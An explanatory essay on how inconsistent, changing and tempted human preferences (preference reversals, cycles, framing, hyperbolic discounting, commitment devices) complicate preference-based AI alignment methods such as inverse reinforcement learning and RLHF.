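# Inconsistent and changing human preferences, and what they mean for an AI that tries to satisfy what people want

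## Inconsistent, changing and self-defeating preferences, and how AI learns what people want

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. Economists use preferences to describe and predict what people do. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use them as a target for machines, which should find out what a person wants and then bring about as much of it as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the preferentist approach and describes it as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably according to human values.

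A person's preferences often conflict with each other. She may choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one she turned down. She may want at forty what she disliked at twenty, or decide at noon to skip dessert and then order it at eight. An AI that tries to satisfy her preferences needs a rule for these cases, but the usual methods for learning preferences start from the assumption that her behaviour reflects a single consistent ranking.

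### What it takes to maximise what someone wants

The theory relies mainly on two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z.

A utility function assigns a number to every option, so that u(x) is at least u(y) exactly when a person ranks x at least as high as y. The psychologist Amos Tversky explains in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that such a function can exist only if her preferences are transitive. For a finite or countable set of options, transitivity is also sufficient, assuming she can rank any two options. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

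When outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the theory's conditions, adds two to the list for such cases. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is preferred. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome never outweighs everything else. Preferences are coherent when they contain no cycles or contradictions, so that one utility function can represent them.

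A system that maximises what a person wants looks for the option that no other option beats, but in a cycle of preferences every option loses to another. The designer can add a rule for such cases, but then the rule decides the outcome instead of the person's preferences. Incomplete preferences cause a similar problem. If a person has no ranking between two careers, the system can't follow an instruction to pick the one they prefer.

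Two common ways to find out what someone prefers are to observe her choices and to ask her. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to her based on her choices, and a stated preference is one she reports when asked. If her preferences are coherent and she acts on them and reports them honestly, the two agree. If not, they can differ, and two choices she makes a minute apart can also conflict.

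### Contradiction, change and broken plans

"Inconsistent" covers three situations that call for different responses.

- Someone can contradict herself at a single time. She ranks A above B under one description and B above A under another, or her preferences run in a circle, although neither the options nor her information have changed.
- Her preferences can change over the years. Parenthood, illness or a new hobby may alter what she cares about. Each ranking may be perfectly coherent while it lasts; the problem for an AI is which one to serve, above all when a decision today binds the person she will be later.
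- She can act against her own plan. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) has a homely example: a person plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break, watches it, and then prefers to watch another. Preferences that reverse in this way as the moment of choice approaches, with nothing new learned, are time-inconsistent. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to rewards close at hand, is a common model of them.

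The remedies differ too. An assistant that suspects a contradiction can rephrase the question or show the person both answers. One that suspects a change can ask for the person's current view. These steps don't help much when someone is tempted, because asking again at that moment only gets the same answer.

Inconsistent, changing and self-defeating preferences can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person badly although each choice in it looked fine. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with the simplest model at $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and so on, and each time the extra cost looks negligible. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car but would rather have the simple one, because all the extras together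 are not worth $504 to him. His preferences form a cycle, and the series of choices has served him badly. He could also explain the reversal as a change of taste along the way, which Tversky suggests is one reason people overlook their own cycles.

### Three classic experiments

The best-known evidence that people contradict themselves comes from questions about gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic paired bets of nearly equal expected value. In each pair, the P bet offered a high chance of a modest win, such as a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The $ bet offered a smaller chance of a large win, such as a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an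 hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

If choices and prices both express one underlying utility, the chosen bet should get the higher price. Yet 127 of the 173 students (73%) asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Students chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher in 3.1%. Carelessness does not explain these reversals, because slips should produce them in both directions, and equally often in the version of the "pure error" hypothesis that comes closest to the data.

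The first experiment used imaginary money. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. They had long instructions and practice, and saw their earlier answers before giving final ones. Six reversed their preference every time they had chosen the P bet, and five more sometimes did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

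Their explanation is that the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and pays more attention to the odds. An AI that learned from prices would give many of these students the $ bet, while one that learned from choices would give them the P bet, and both would be relying on good data.

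Tversky looked for cycles in people's preferences. He built five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e), with the prize falling by 25 cents and the chance of winning rising by 1/24 at each step. The cards showed the prize in figures but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the bigger prize between neighbours, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in probability between a and e is easy to see, and the same person may well choose e over a.

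Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Eight showed signs of this pattern and came back for five weekly sessions, in which they judged each pair 20 times in all. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose a over e only 15% of the time. Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of the eight. Most of his participants said afterwards that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe the choices they had made.

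Because he had picked the eight participants for their tendency to cycle, the study shows that an experimenter can produce cycles, but not how common they are. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined his data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. But in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used lotteries designed to produce cycles and found that cycles could be the most frequent pattern, even after considering explanations based on noisy but transitive preferences. It seems that the right set of options can produce cycles, and that their frequency in ordinary life is unsettled.

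The third experiment varied only the wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600; 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These options were equivalent to the first pair, but only 22% took the certain one.

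Different people answered the two versions, so the study doesn't show any individual contradicting themselves. Still, if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched programmes under the other wording (72% minus 22%). The effect has replicated well. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, includes a 2014 replication by Klein and colleagues with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) tested whether loose phrasing in the original had caused the effect, and found that it persisted with precise wording.

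A less famous problem in the same article does catch individuals. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions side by side:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most of them (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. That pair is better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better pair. This leaves little doubt about what people want once they see the totals, and suggests that those who chose the worse pair had not put the two decisions together.

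### The money pump

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are a mistake is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates it with a job offer from 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title outweighs slightly lower pay, but she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, and the dean lets her swap A for C for $20, then C for B for $20, then B for A for another $20. She ends up with A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

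The obvious reply is that she should look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that at the last step she would trade B for A− (contract A minus some money). Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with A−, and she prefers C to that. So she makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, which stops the pump.

Her foresight doesn't protect her if the dean changes the order of his offers. He first offers A−, and if she takes it, the offers stop. If she refuses, he offers B on the same terms, and if she refuses that, C. If she refuses all three, she keeps A without paying.

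1. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers C to A.
2. At the middle offer she is therefore really choosing between B and C, and would take B.
3. At the first offer she is really choosing between A− and B, and takes A−.

She pays for a contract she could have had for free, and she does it with her eyes open.

The money pump proves less than people often think. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity. He adds that critics dispute both the step from the cycle to exploitation and the step from exploitation to irrationality. One objection is that a resolute person, who makes a plan and sticks to it, could refuse all three offers. The argument also assumes that her preferences stay the same throughout, so it doesn't count against someone whose tastes change.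 Nor does it show which of the three preferences to drop, so an AI trying to repair her cycle would need some other basis for choosing.

There is also the question of whether anyone is out there pumping. Tversky doubted that his students were irrational: rules of thumb save effort and may come close to what a person really wants, so long as the world is not set up to take advantage of them. His experiment was set up to do exactly that. (So, one might add, is a good deal of advertising.)

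Lichtenstein and Slovic tried the argument on 11 of the students who had played for real money, interviewing them and pressing them to remove their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after the experimenter had walked them through a money pump, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. In one transcript, a student had chosen bet B over bet A three times, but his last prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. Someone could sell him A for 550, let him trade it for B, and buy B back for 400, and he would lose 150 points each time.

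### How machines learn what people want

Machine-learning researchers usually say "reward" where economists say "utility". A reward function gives each outcome or step a number for how good it is for the person. Nobody can write down the full function for everyday life, so researchers usually infer it from what people do or say.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It needs a model of how behaviour follows from reward, because people do not always pick what is best for them. The most common model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, is called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice c is

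P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit she always picks the best.

Suppose a household assistant notices that someone walks past the nearest café to a farther one on eight mornings out of ten. With two options, the formula gives the odds of choosing one over the other as exp(β × the difference in utility). The observed odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The assistant can't work out β and the difference separately from these choices alone. If it assumes β = 1, the farther café is better by 1.39 units, and if it assumes β = 2, by half that.

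The model also treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from it systematically, citing framing effects among their examples. The students who priced the $ bet too high nearly all erred in the same direction, and a model that allows only for random error will treat that bias as a preference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate or choose as better. In the common version a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the one she prefers. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly on it. The link between judgments and reward is the Bradley-Terry formula:

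P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β included in the reward r. The predicted probabilities depend only on the gap r(A) − r(B). If the gap is zero, the formula predicts an even split, and if it is about 0.85, the formula predicts that A is chosen 70% of the time.

This method can't exactly match the answers of a person whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose she compares each pair of A, B and C equally often, and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. To match her answers, A's reward would have to be about 0.85 above B's, B's 0.85 above C's, and C's 0.85 above A's. These differences add up to about 2.54, but they would have to add up to zero because they start and end at A.

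The fitting procedure finds the rewards that make her answers most probable. It measures fit by the logarithm of that probability, which has diminishing returns. The reward gaps in the three comparisons must add up to zero, so widening one gap in the direction she prefers shifts the others the opposite way, which loses more fit than it gains. Because all three comparisons have the same 70/30 split, the best fit makes the three gaps equal, so each gap is zero and A, B and C get the same reward.

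The method would assign exactly the same reward to someone who tossed a coin every time, even though the first person has definite, repeatable leanings and the coin-tosser has none. The difference still shows in how well the model fits her answers. Its average error on them (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave them) is 0.69, whereas a model free to set each pair separately would reach 0.61. A developer who checks for this gap can find the cycle, but the language model trained on the reward cannot. Any small extra consideration, such as a slight bonus for shorter answers, will therefore decide among the options, even though she had definite leanings among them.

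Much the same would happen with Tversky's student. Across all his comparisons, each of the five gambles won between 46% and 54% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to his choices gives the gambles nearly equal rewards and predicts no split more lopsided than about 56 to 44, although his actual choices split 85 to 15 on several pairs. More data would not help, because any model that gives each option a single score and predicts that the higher-scoring option will win more often must be transitive, as Tversky noted.

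Changes of mind can disappear in the same way. Someone might always choose fruit over cake when ordering for next week, but cake over fruit when ordering for tonight. If the training data contain equal numbers of both orders and omit when each meal was due, the model fits equal rewards to fruit and cake, as if she were indifferent between them.

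## Why people throw temptations away

As a graduate student in economics, Richard Thaler gave a dinner for some fellow economics students and put out a large bowl of cashews while the food was cooking. They soon ate half of them. Thaler put the bowl in the pantry, and when he came back his guests thanked him. Then they began to wonder why they were grateful. Thaler told the story in his Nobel lecture, published by the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. According to UChicago News' *Prof. Richard Thaler delivers Nobel Prize lecture* (2017), his work in behavioural economics began with that bowl of cashews.

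The guests' thanks contradicted a basic rule of the theory they were studying. Someone with coherent preferences can always turn down an option she doesn't want, so an extra option can't make her worse off. In symbols, the value of a menu A is the utility of the best thing on it:

U(A) = max u(x), over all x in A

Adding an option to a menu can't make the best option on it worse. While the bowl of nuts was on the table, each guest could eat them or leave them, and once Thaler moved it to the pantry, she could no longer eat them. A guest who wanted to stop eating could already have done so, and one who wanted to continue was worse off, so neither had a reason to thank him.

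People also give up money for this kind of restriction. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, mention Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. The clubs were popular even though an ordinary savings account looked better in every respect. Shefrin and Thaler attribute this popularity to savers valuing the clubs as a means of self-control.

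### From Odysseus to the planner and the doer

A theory of such behaviour already existed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus, about to sail past the Sirens and their fatal song, tells his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz then imagines a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan whenever she likes. He shows that she will generally revise it even if nothing unexpected happens.

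Her response depends on whether she foresees this. If she doesn't, she will typically be what Strotz calls a spendthrift. If she does, she can "precommit", either by closing off future options or by arranging a penalty for her future self. Or she can consider only plans she will actually follow, which is how Strotz defines thrift.

Economists were slow to take this up. The psychologist George Ainslie found preference reversals in pigeons, and later in people. In 1980 the economist Thomas Schelling described the smoker as two selves, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. Shefrin and Thaler turned the idea of two selves into a formal model, published in its final form in 1981. They treat a person as a small organisation with one planner, who takes the long view, and a series of doers, one for each period, who want only the pleasure of that period. The doers control what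 the person consumes, and what they want can conflict with the planner's aims.

In his lecture, Thaler describes two tools the planner can use, commitment (such as putting the nuts out of reach) and guilt. Guilt makes the doer stop sooner, but it also makes every bite less enjoyable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awards the prize, counted this model among Thaler's contributions.

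### How discounting makes plans reverse

Strotz traced the reversals to discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. If d(t) is the weight of a reward at delay t, the two best-known forms are

exponential: d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1

hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0

A smaller γ or a larger k means more impatience.

Suppose someone can have $50 on one date or $100 two weeks later, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per week. If the $50 is available today, it is worth 50 to her and the $100 is worth 100/3 (about 33), so she takes the $50. If both dates are ten weeks later, the values are 50/11 (about 4.5) and 100/13 (about 7.7), so she prefers to wait for the $100. Her preference switches one week before the $50 is due, when each sum is worth 25 to her.

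Exponential discounting cannot produce a switch. Moving both rewards n weeks further away multiplies both values by γ^n, so whichever was larger stays larger.

It is also the only form with this property, as Strotz proved. The core of the argument takes a few lines. If rankings never switch, the weight of a reward t+1 weeks away relative to one a week away must equal the weight of a reward t weeks away relative to one today:

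d(t+1)/d(1) = d(t)/d(0)

Let d(t) be the weight a person gives to a reward t weeks away. If d(t+1)/d(1) differed from d(t)/d(0) at any delay t, the person would rank some pair of rewards one way today and the other way a week later. Consistent rankings therefore require the two ratios to be equal. A reward today has full weight, so d(0) = 1 and d(t+1) = d(1) × d(t). Each further week of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1).

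The trouble comes from weighting a pleasure by how far away it is, not from caring more about some dates than others. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. Someone who gives it extra weight because that day is his birthday will give it the same weight as the date approaches. But if he gives it less weight because the day is months away, that weight will rise as the day gets closer, and his plans may change.

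In a study that Thaler published in 1981, hyperbolic discounting fits people's answers better than exponential discounting, but not exactly. People said that $15 now was worth as much to them as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Exponential discounting requires a constant yearly rate, but those answers imply a rate that falls from 277% to 139% and then 63%. The hyperbola's k should also be constant, and it varies less, falling from 4 per year to 3 and then about 1.9.

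A discount rate that falls with delay is only indirect evidence of reversals. Ainslie tested for reversals directly and found that a substantial number of people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. Critics reply that many studies rely on university students, that people differ widely, and that most learn to choose consistently in most situations. It seems safe to say that many people reverse some of their plans in this way, but there is less reason to assume that any particular person's discounting follows a hyperbolic curve.

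### Three ways to deal with a gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a simple example in which a person can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits afterwards. Buying is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so she weights the present step by 1, the next by 1/2 and the one after by 1/3.

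Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home. At the gym door, with the membership paid for, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is still worth 0, so now she would rather go home. She has learned nothing new. The effort counted for 8 when it was one step away and counts for 16 now that it is here, while the benefits have only gone up from 10 to 15.

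Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways in which she might handle this.

- If she is naive, she works out the best plan from where she stands and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. She buys the membership and then goes home, which is worth −1.
- If she is sophisticated, she foresees what she will do at the door. Buying would therefore mean paying for nothing (−1), so she goes home straight away (0).
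- If she is resolute, she keeps to the ranking she had at the start. She buys the membership and exercises (1).

These are all the values she assigns before buying. The sophisticated person saves the membership fee because of her foresight, but she still doesn't exercise. To an observer, she looks just like someone with no interest in fitness. Skalse and Abate go on to prove how much such behaviour can leave uncertain about what a person wants.

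A penalty would help her. Suppose the gym immediately charges members 2 if they go home without exercising. Going home is then worth −2 to her and exercising −1, so she exercises. She never pays the charge, but it raises the value she can expect from the membership from −1 to 1. The charge is a commitment device, a way for a person to remove or penalise an option she expects to tempt her. Field experiments have found that some people accept such terms.

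### What it is worth to be rid of the nuts

Present bias, a simpler form of discounting, is enough to explain the bowl of nuts. Whatever happens now counts in full, and everything later counts half, however much later it is.

Suppose a handful of nuts gives a guest 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and costs her 8 later, in lost appetite and regret. With the bowl in front of her, she counts the pleasure in full and the cost at half:

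6 − 8/2 = 2

So she eats. An hour earlier, both the pleasure and the cost lay in the future:

6/2 − 8/2 = −1

Her planning self would give as much as 1 unit of money or effort to get rid of the nuts before the evening starts.

In this model, a person will sacrifice something to get rid of a temptation only if she expects to give in to it. A naive guest expects to leave the nuts alone, so she sees no point in throwing them away, and then she eats them. A resolute guest leaves them alone as planned. If a guest who discounts exponentially thinks beforehand that eating the nuts is a bad idea, she still thinks so at the table.

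The numbers may also explain why putting the nuts in a pantry was enough. The tempted self would accept up to 2 in inconvenience to get the nuts back, so a bin within arm's reach would not protect her. But a guest who has to walk to the kitchen must wait a minute for them. If a minute is long enough to count as "later", a handful is again worth −1 to her, and she stays in her chair. By the same reasoning, she should have protested when Thaler reached for the bowl and thanked him once it was gone, but his story mentions only the thanks. Thaler adds that more tempting nuts might have required a more binding commitment, such as flushing them down the toilet.

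This simple form of present bias can't explain every reversal, because it predicts reversals only when one of the rewards is immediate. Some of Ainslie's subjects preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine, but not $50 in twelve months to $100 in eighteen.

The calculation also doesn't show that the guest is right to discard the nuts. Shefrin and Thaler make this point against Strotz with the example of a man who at three in the afternoon would rather have fish for dinner, but at dinner time would rather have meat. He shops at three and knows that his preference will change. He has a reason to buy fish only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one.

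They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. If he telephoned his order at three, he would order the right amount. Committing early makes sense for him because he regards his preference in the restaurant as a bias. Strotz had written that he would trust a person's decisions about saving if they did not take effect for a couple of years. Shefrin and Thaler reply that his model gives no basis for this trust, which is his own value judgement. They instead assume that the person shares the judgement and so wants to resist the temptation.

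### When resisting has a price

So far, the person who discards the nuts would otherwise have eaten them, but people may also avoid temptations they would have resisted. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows she will crave a hamburger at noon. If the menu has both, she may well resist and order the vegetarian dish. But resisting is unpleasant, so she picks a vegetarian restaurant.

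They give each option two numbers. The first, u, is how good the option is by her own calm ranking, the one she uses when she can commit herself in advance. The second, v, is how strongly it tempts her. The value of a menu A is then

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both ranging over A

At the table she chooses the option with the largest u + v, a compromise between her judgement (u) and her craving (v). The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option on the menu minus the v of the one she chooses. An option can therefore lower the value of a menu even if she never chooses it.

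In the nuts example, going without has u = 0 and v = 0, and eating has u = −1, as the planning self judged earlier. If the temptation to eat is weak, with v = 0.6, eating scores −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and going without scores 0, so she leaves the nuts alone. Sitting next to the bowl still lowers her utility by 0.6, and she would give up as much as that to have it removed. If v = 3, eating scores 2, so she eats. The menu is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, and she would give up as much as 1 to have the bowl removed.

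| Model | With the bowl on the table | Most she would pay to discard it |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | eats | 1 |
| Gul and Pesendorfer, v = 3 | eats | 1 |
| Gul and Pesendorfer, v = 0.6 | resists, at a cost of 0.6 | 0.6 |

If someone pays 0.5 to have the nuts taken away, she could be any of the three. An observer could learn more only by leaving the bowl in place and watching whether she eats, which is impossible once she has discarded the nuts. Even if the nuts stayed, the observer could only identify the person who resists, because the other two would both eat. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that in the limiting case, where resisting is too hard ever to be worthwhile, their model implies the same behaviour as Strotz's.

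The models differ on whether discarding the nuts does her any good. In Strotz's model her preferences change, so her earlier and later selves are like two people with opposed interests. Removing the nuts helps one and hurts the other, so it isn't a clear gain for her as a whole, which would require every self to be better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model her preferences don't change. She has one steady ranking of menus, which puts a table without the bowl above a table with it, so she is better off when the bowl is gone. An AI assistant that inferred her wishes from what she eats might notice that she never touches the nuts, wrongly conclude that the bowl does no harm, and keep filling it.

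Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes what they call set betweenness, which means that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. They concede that temptation might violate this assumption, for example by building up so that nuts and crisps together are worse than either alone. In *Temptation Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation, some of which may matter in applications, and propose weaker conditions. So there are probably more explanations for discarding the bowl than the table lists.

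### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

The resolute person did best at the gym, and she doesn't need to keep temptations out of her pantry. The philosophical difficulty is that, at the gym door, she exercises even though she would rather go home. If rationality means acting well in light of one's preferences, that looks like a mistake.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* uses its coffee break example to examine the difficulty. At the start of the break, the viewer prefers watching one episode to none, and none to two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one, and one to none. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that watching one episode will lead her to watch two, so she watches none. Yet at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none.

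The philosopher Edward McClennen argues that resolution is rational in cases like this. By sticking to one episode, the resolute viewer does better than the sophisticated viewer, according to the preferences she has before, during and after the temptation. David Gauthier proposes a similar test, which she passes because, even while tempted, she is better off keeping her resolution than if she had never made it.

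But the gym-goer fails both tests. At the door she values exercising at −1, while never having joined would have been worth 0, so by her preferences at that moment the resolution has made her worse off. McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments therefore don't justify resolution in every case where it is better by the planning self's preferences.

They may not work for the viewer either. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* objects that the best policy, judged by her preferences while tempted, is one that lets her watch both episodes. Comparing her earlier and later selves to partners who cooperate for mutual benefit may not help either, because the later self never agreed to the deal if they are separate parties, and if they are one person, she has changed her mind about its terms.

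Gauthier also observed that even while she is tempted, she may want to stop at one episode tomorrow, and he thought she should apply that preference to today. The objection is that she would prefer a rule of one episode every day with an exception for this afternoon.

Richard Holton explains this in terms of judgements and intentions instead of preferences. In his account, people form resolutions to withstand inclinations they expect to have later, and it can be rational to keep a resolution by not reconsidering it. On this view, the gym-goer's mistake would be to weigh the pros and cons again at the door.

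*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* favours a simpler answer. The viewer's preference at the moment of choice may not be the final standard for judging her choice. If she has wanted to get her work done all along, and the craving only hides this from her for a while, then stopping after one episode serves what she wants, and we need no special theory of resolution to account for it. This answer works only if she has a stable desire beneath her shifting preferences, and the shift alone doesn't show that she does.

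### Alice and her assistant

Thaler's guests had a host to take the nuts away. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks an AI to play a similar role. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

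Carroll and colleagues use Alice's case to argue against the usual assumption that a person's reward function stays the same. Alice has given the assistant two instructions, and it can't follow both. Before it can act on her preferences, someone has to decide whether to count the earlier ones, the later ones or some combination.

A pantry door works without any such decision. If the assistant always follows the most recent instruction, it is useless as a commitment device, because Alice can cancel the refusal at any time. If she is sophisticated, she will foresee this and not bother to ask for it. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, she would still have to resist temptation herself, because fast food remains on the menu. An assistant that always follows the first instruction protects her from her cravings, but it also holds her to the refusal when she changes her mind for some other reason.

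Her second request might come from a passing temptation, like the guest's appetite for nuts. It might come from a settled change of mind about how she wants to live, or her doctor might have told her that she no longer needs the diet. The assistant can't tell which from the two requests alone.

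## The view that an AI should recover the true preference behind mistakes

One way to handle Alice's two requests is to treat one as a mistake. On this view, people have preferences but often fail to act on them because they are misinformed, distracted or tempted. An assistant with a good model of these errors could infer what Alice prefers from what she does, and try to satisfy that preference.

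In some cases hardly anyone would object to this view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational might well conclude that he wanted to lose. In retail energy markets where suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the view but accept that it may be reasonable to call these choices mistakes, since customers can be assumed to want to pay less.

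The view appears in AI alignment and in behavioural welfare economics, where economists try to measure how well off people are while accepting that people often choose irrationally.

### Purified preferences

Infante and colleagues take the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In this approach, an economist treats choices that break the rules of rational choice as errors and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without those errors.

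The best-known advocates are Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They describe a cafeteria where customers are more likely to take whatever the director displays prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing what they choose. Sunstein and Thaler want planners like her to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

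The economists Bernheim and Rangel have worked out how to do this with data. They discard choices made while something impaired a person's ability to process information or act on her plans, then keep only the rankings that stay the same across all the remaining circumstances. This can leave many pairs of options unranked.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would fit a psychological model to the answers, with parameters for how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. Then they would set those parameters to their unbiased values and let the physician choose using the corrected model. AI researchers who take this view similarly model a person's preferences together with her biases, then have the AI act on the preferences alone.

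### Donuts and the vegetarian cafe

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman start with someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A method that treats her errors as random noise may predict her behaviour well but still get her values wrong.

Their test case is a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. There are two donut stores, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. One donut store is slightly nearer to the start, and the shortest route to the cafe passes the other. In one episode, the walker takes that route and goes into the donut store on the way. This makes little sense whatever she prefers. If she wanted donuts, the other store was nearer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. In another episode, she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store, and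 eats at the cafe.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks if the first walker is naive and the second is sophisticated. In the model, the probability that a walker in place s takes action a is

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected EU of her next action, at delay d + 1

Here d is the delay, U is the utility of the action, k is the strength of discounting, and α has the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. When the walker acts, d is 0. The two types differ only in how they predict their own next choice. The naive walker uses a delay of d + 1, assuming she will choose then as she would now. The sophisticated walker resets the delay to 0, because the choice will be immediate by then.

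Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so that an option can be pleasant now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose k = 1, and a donut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later. The cafe is worth nothing on arrival and x a step later. The nearer donut store is three steps from the start, the farther one is four, and the cafe is two steps beyond that. At the start, the walker's values are

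nearer donut store: 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8

cafe: x/8

and at the door of the farther donut store they are

donuts: 8 − 6/2 = 5

cafe: x/4

Leaving noise aside, a naive walker sets out for the cafe only if its value to her, x, is above 6.4, and goes in for donuts only if x is below 20. So if she eats donuts after this walk, x must be between 6.4 and 20. Without discounting, the donuts are worth only 8 − 6 = 2.

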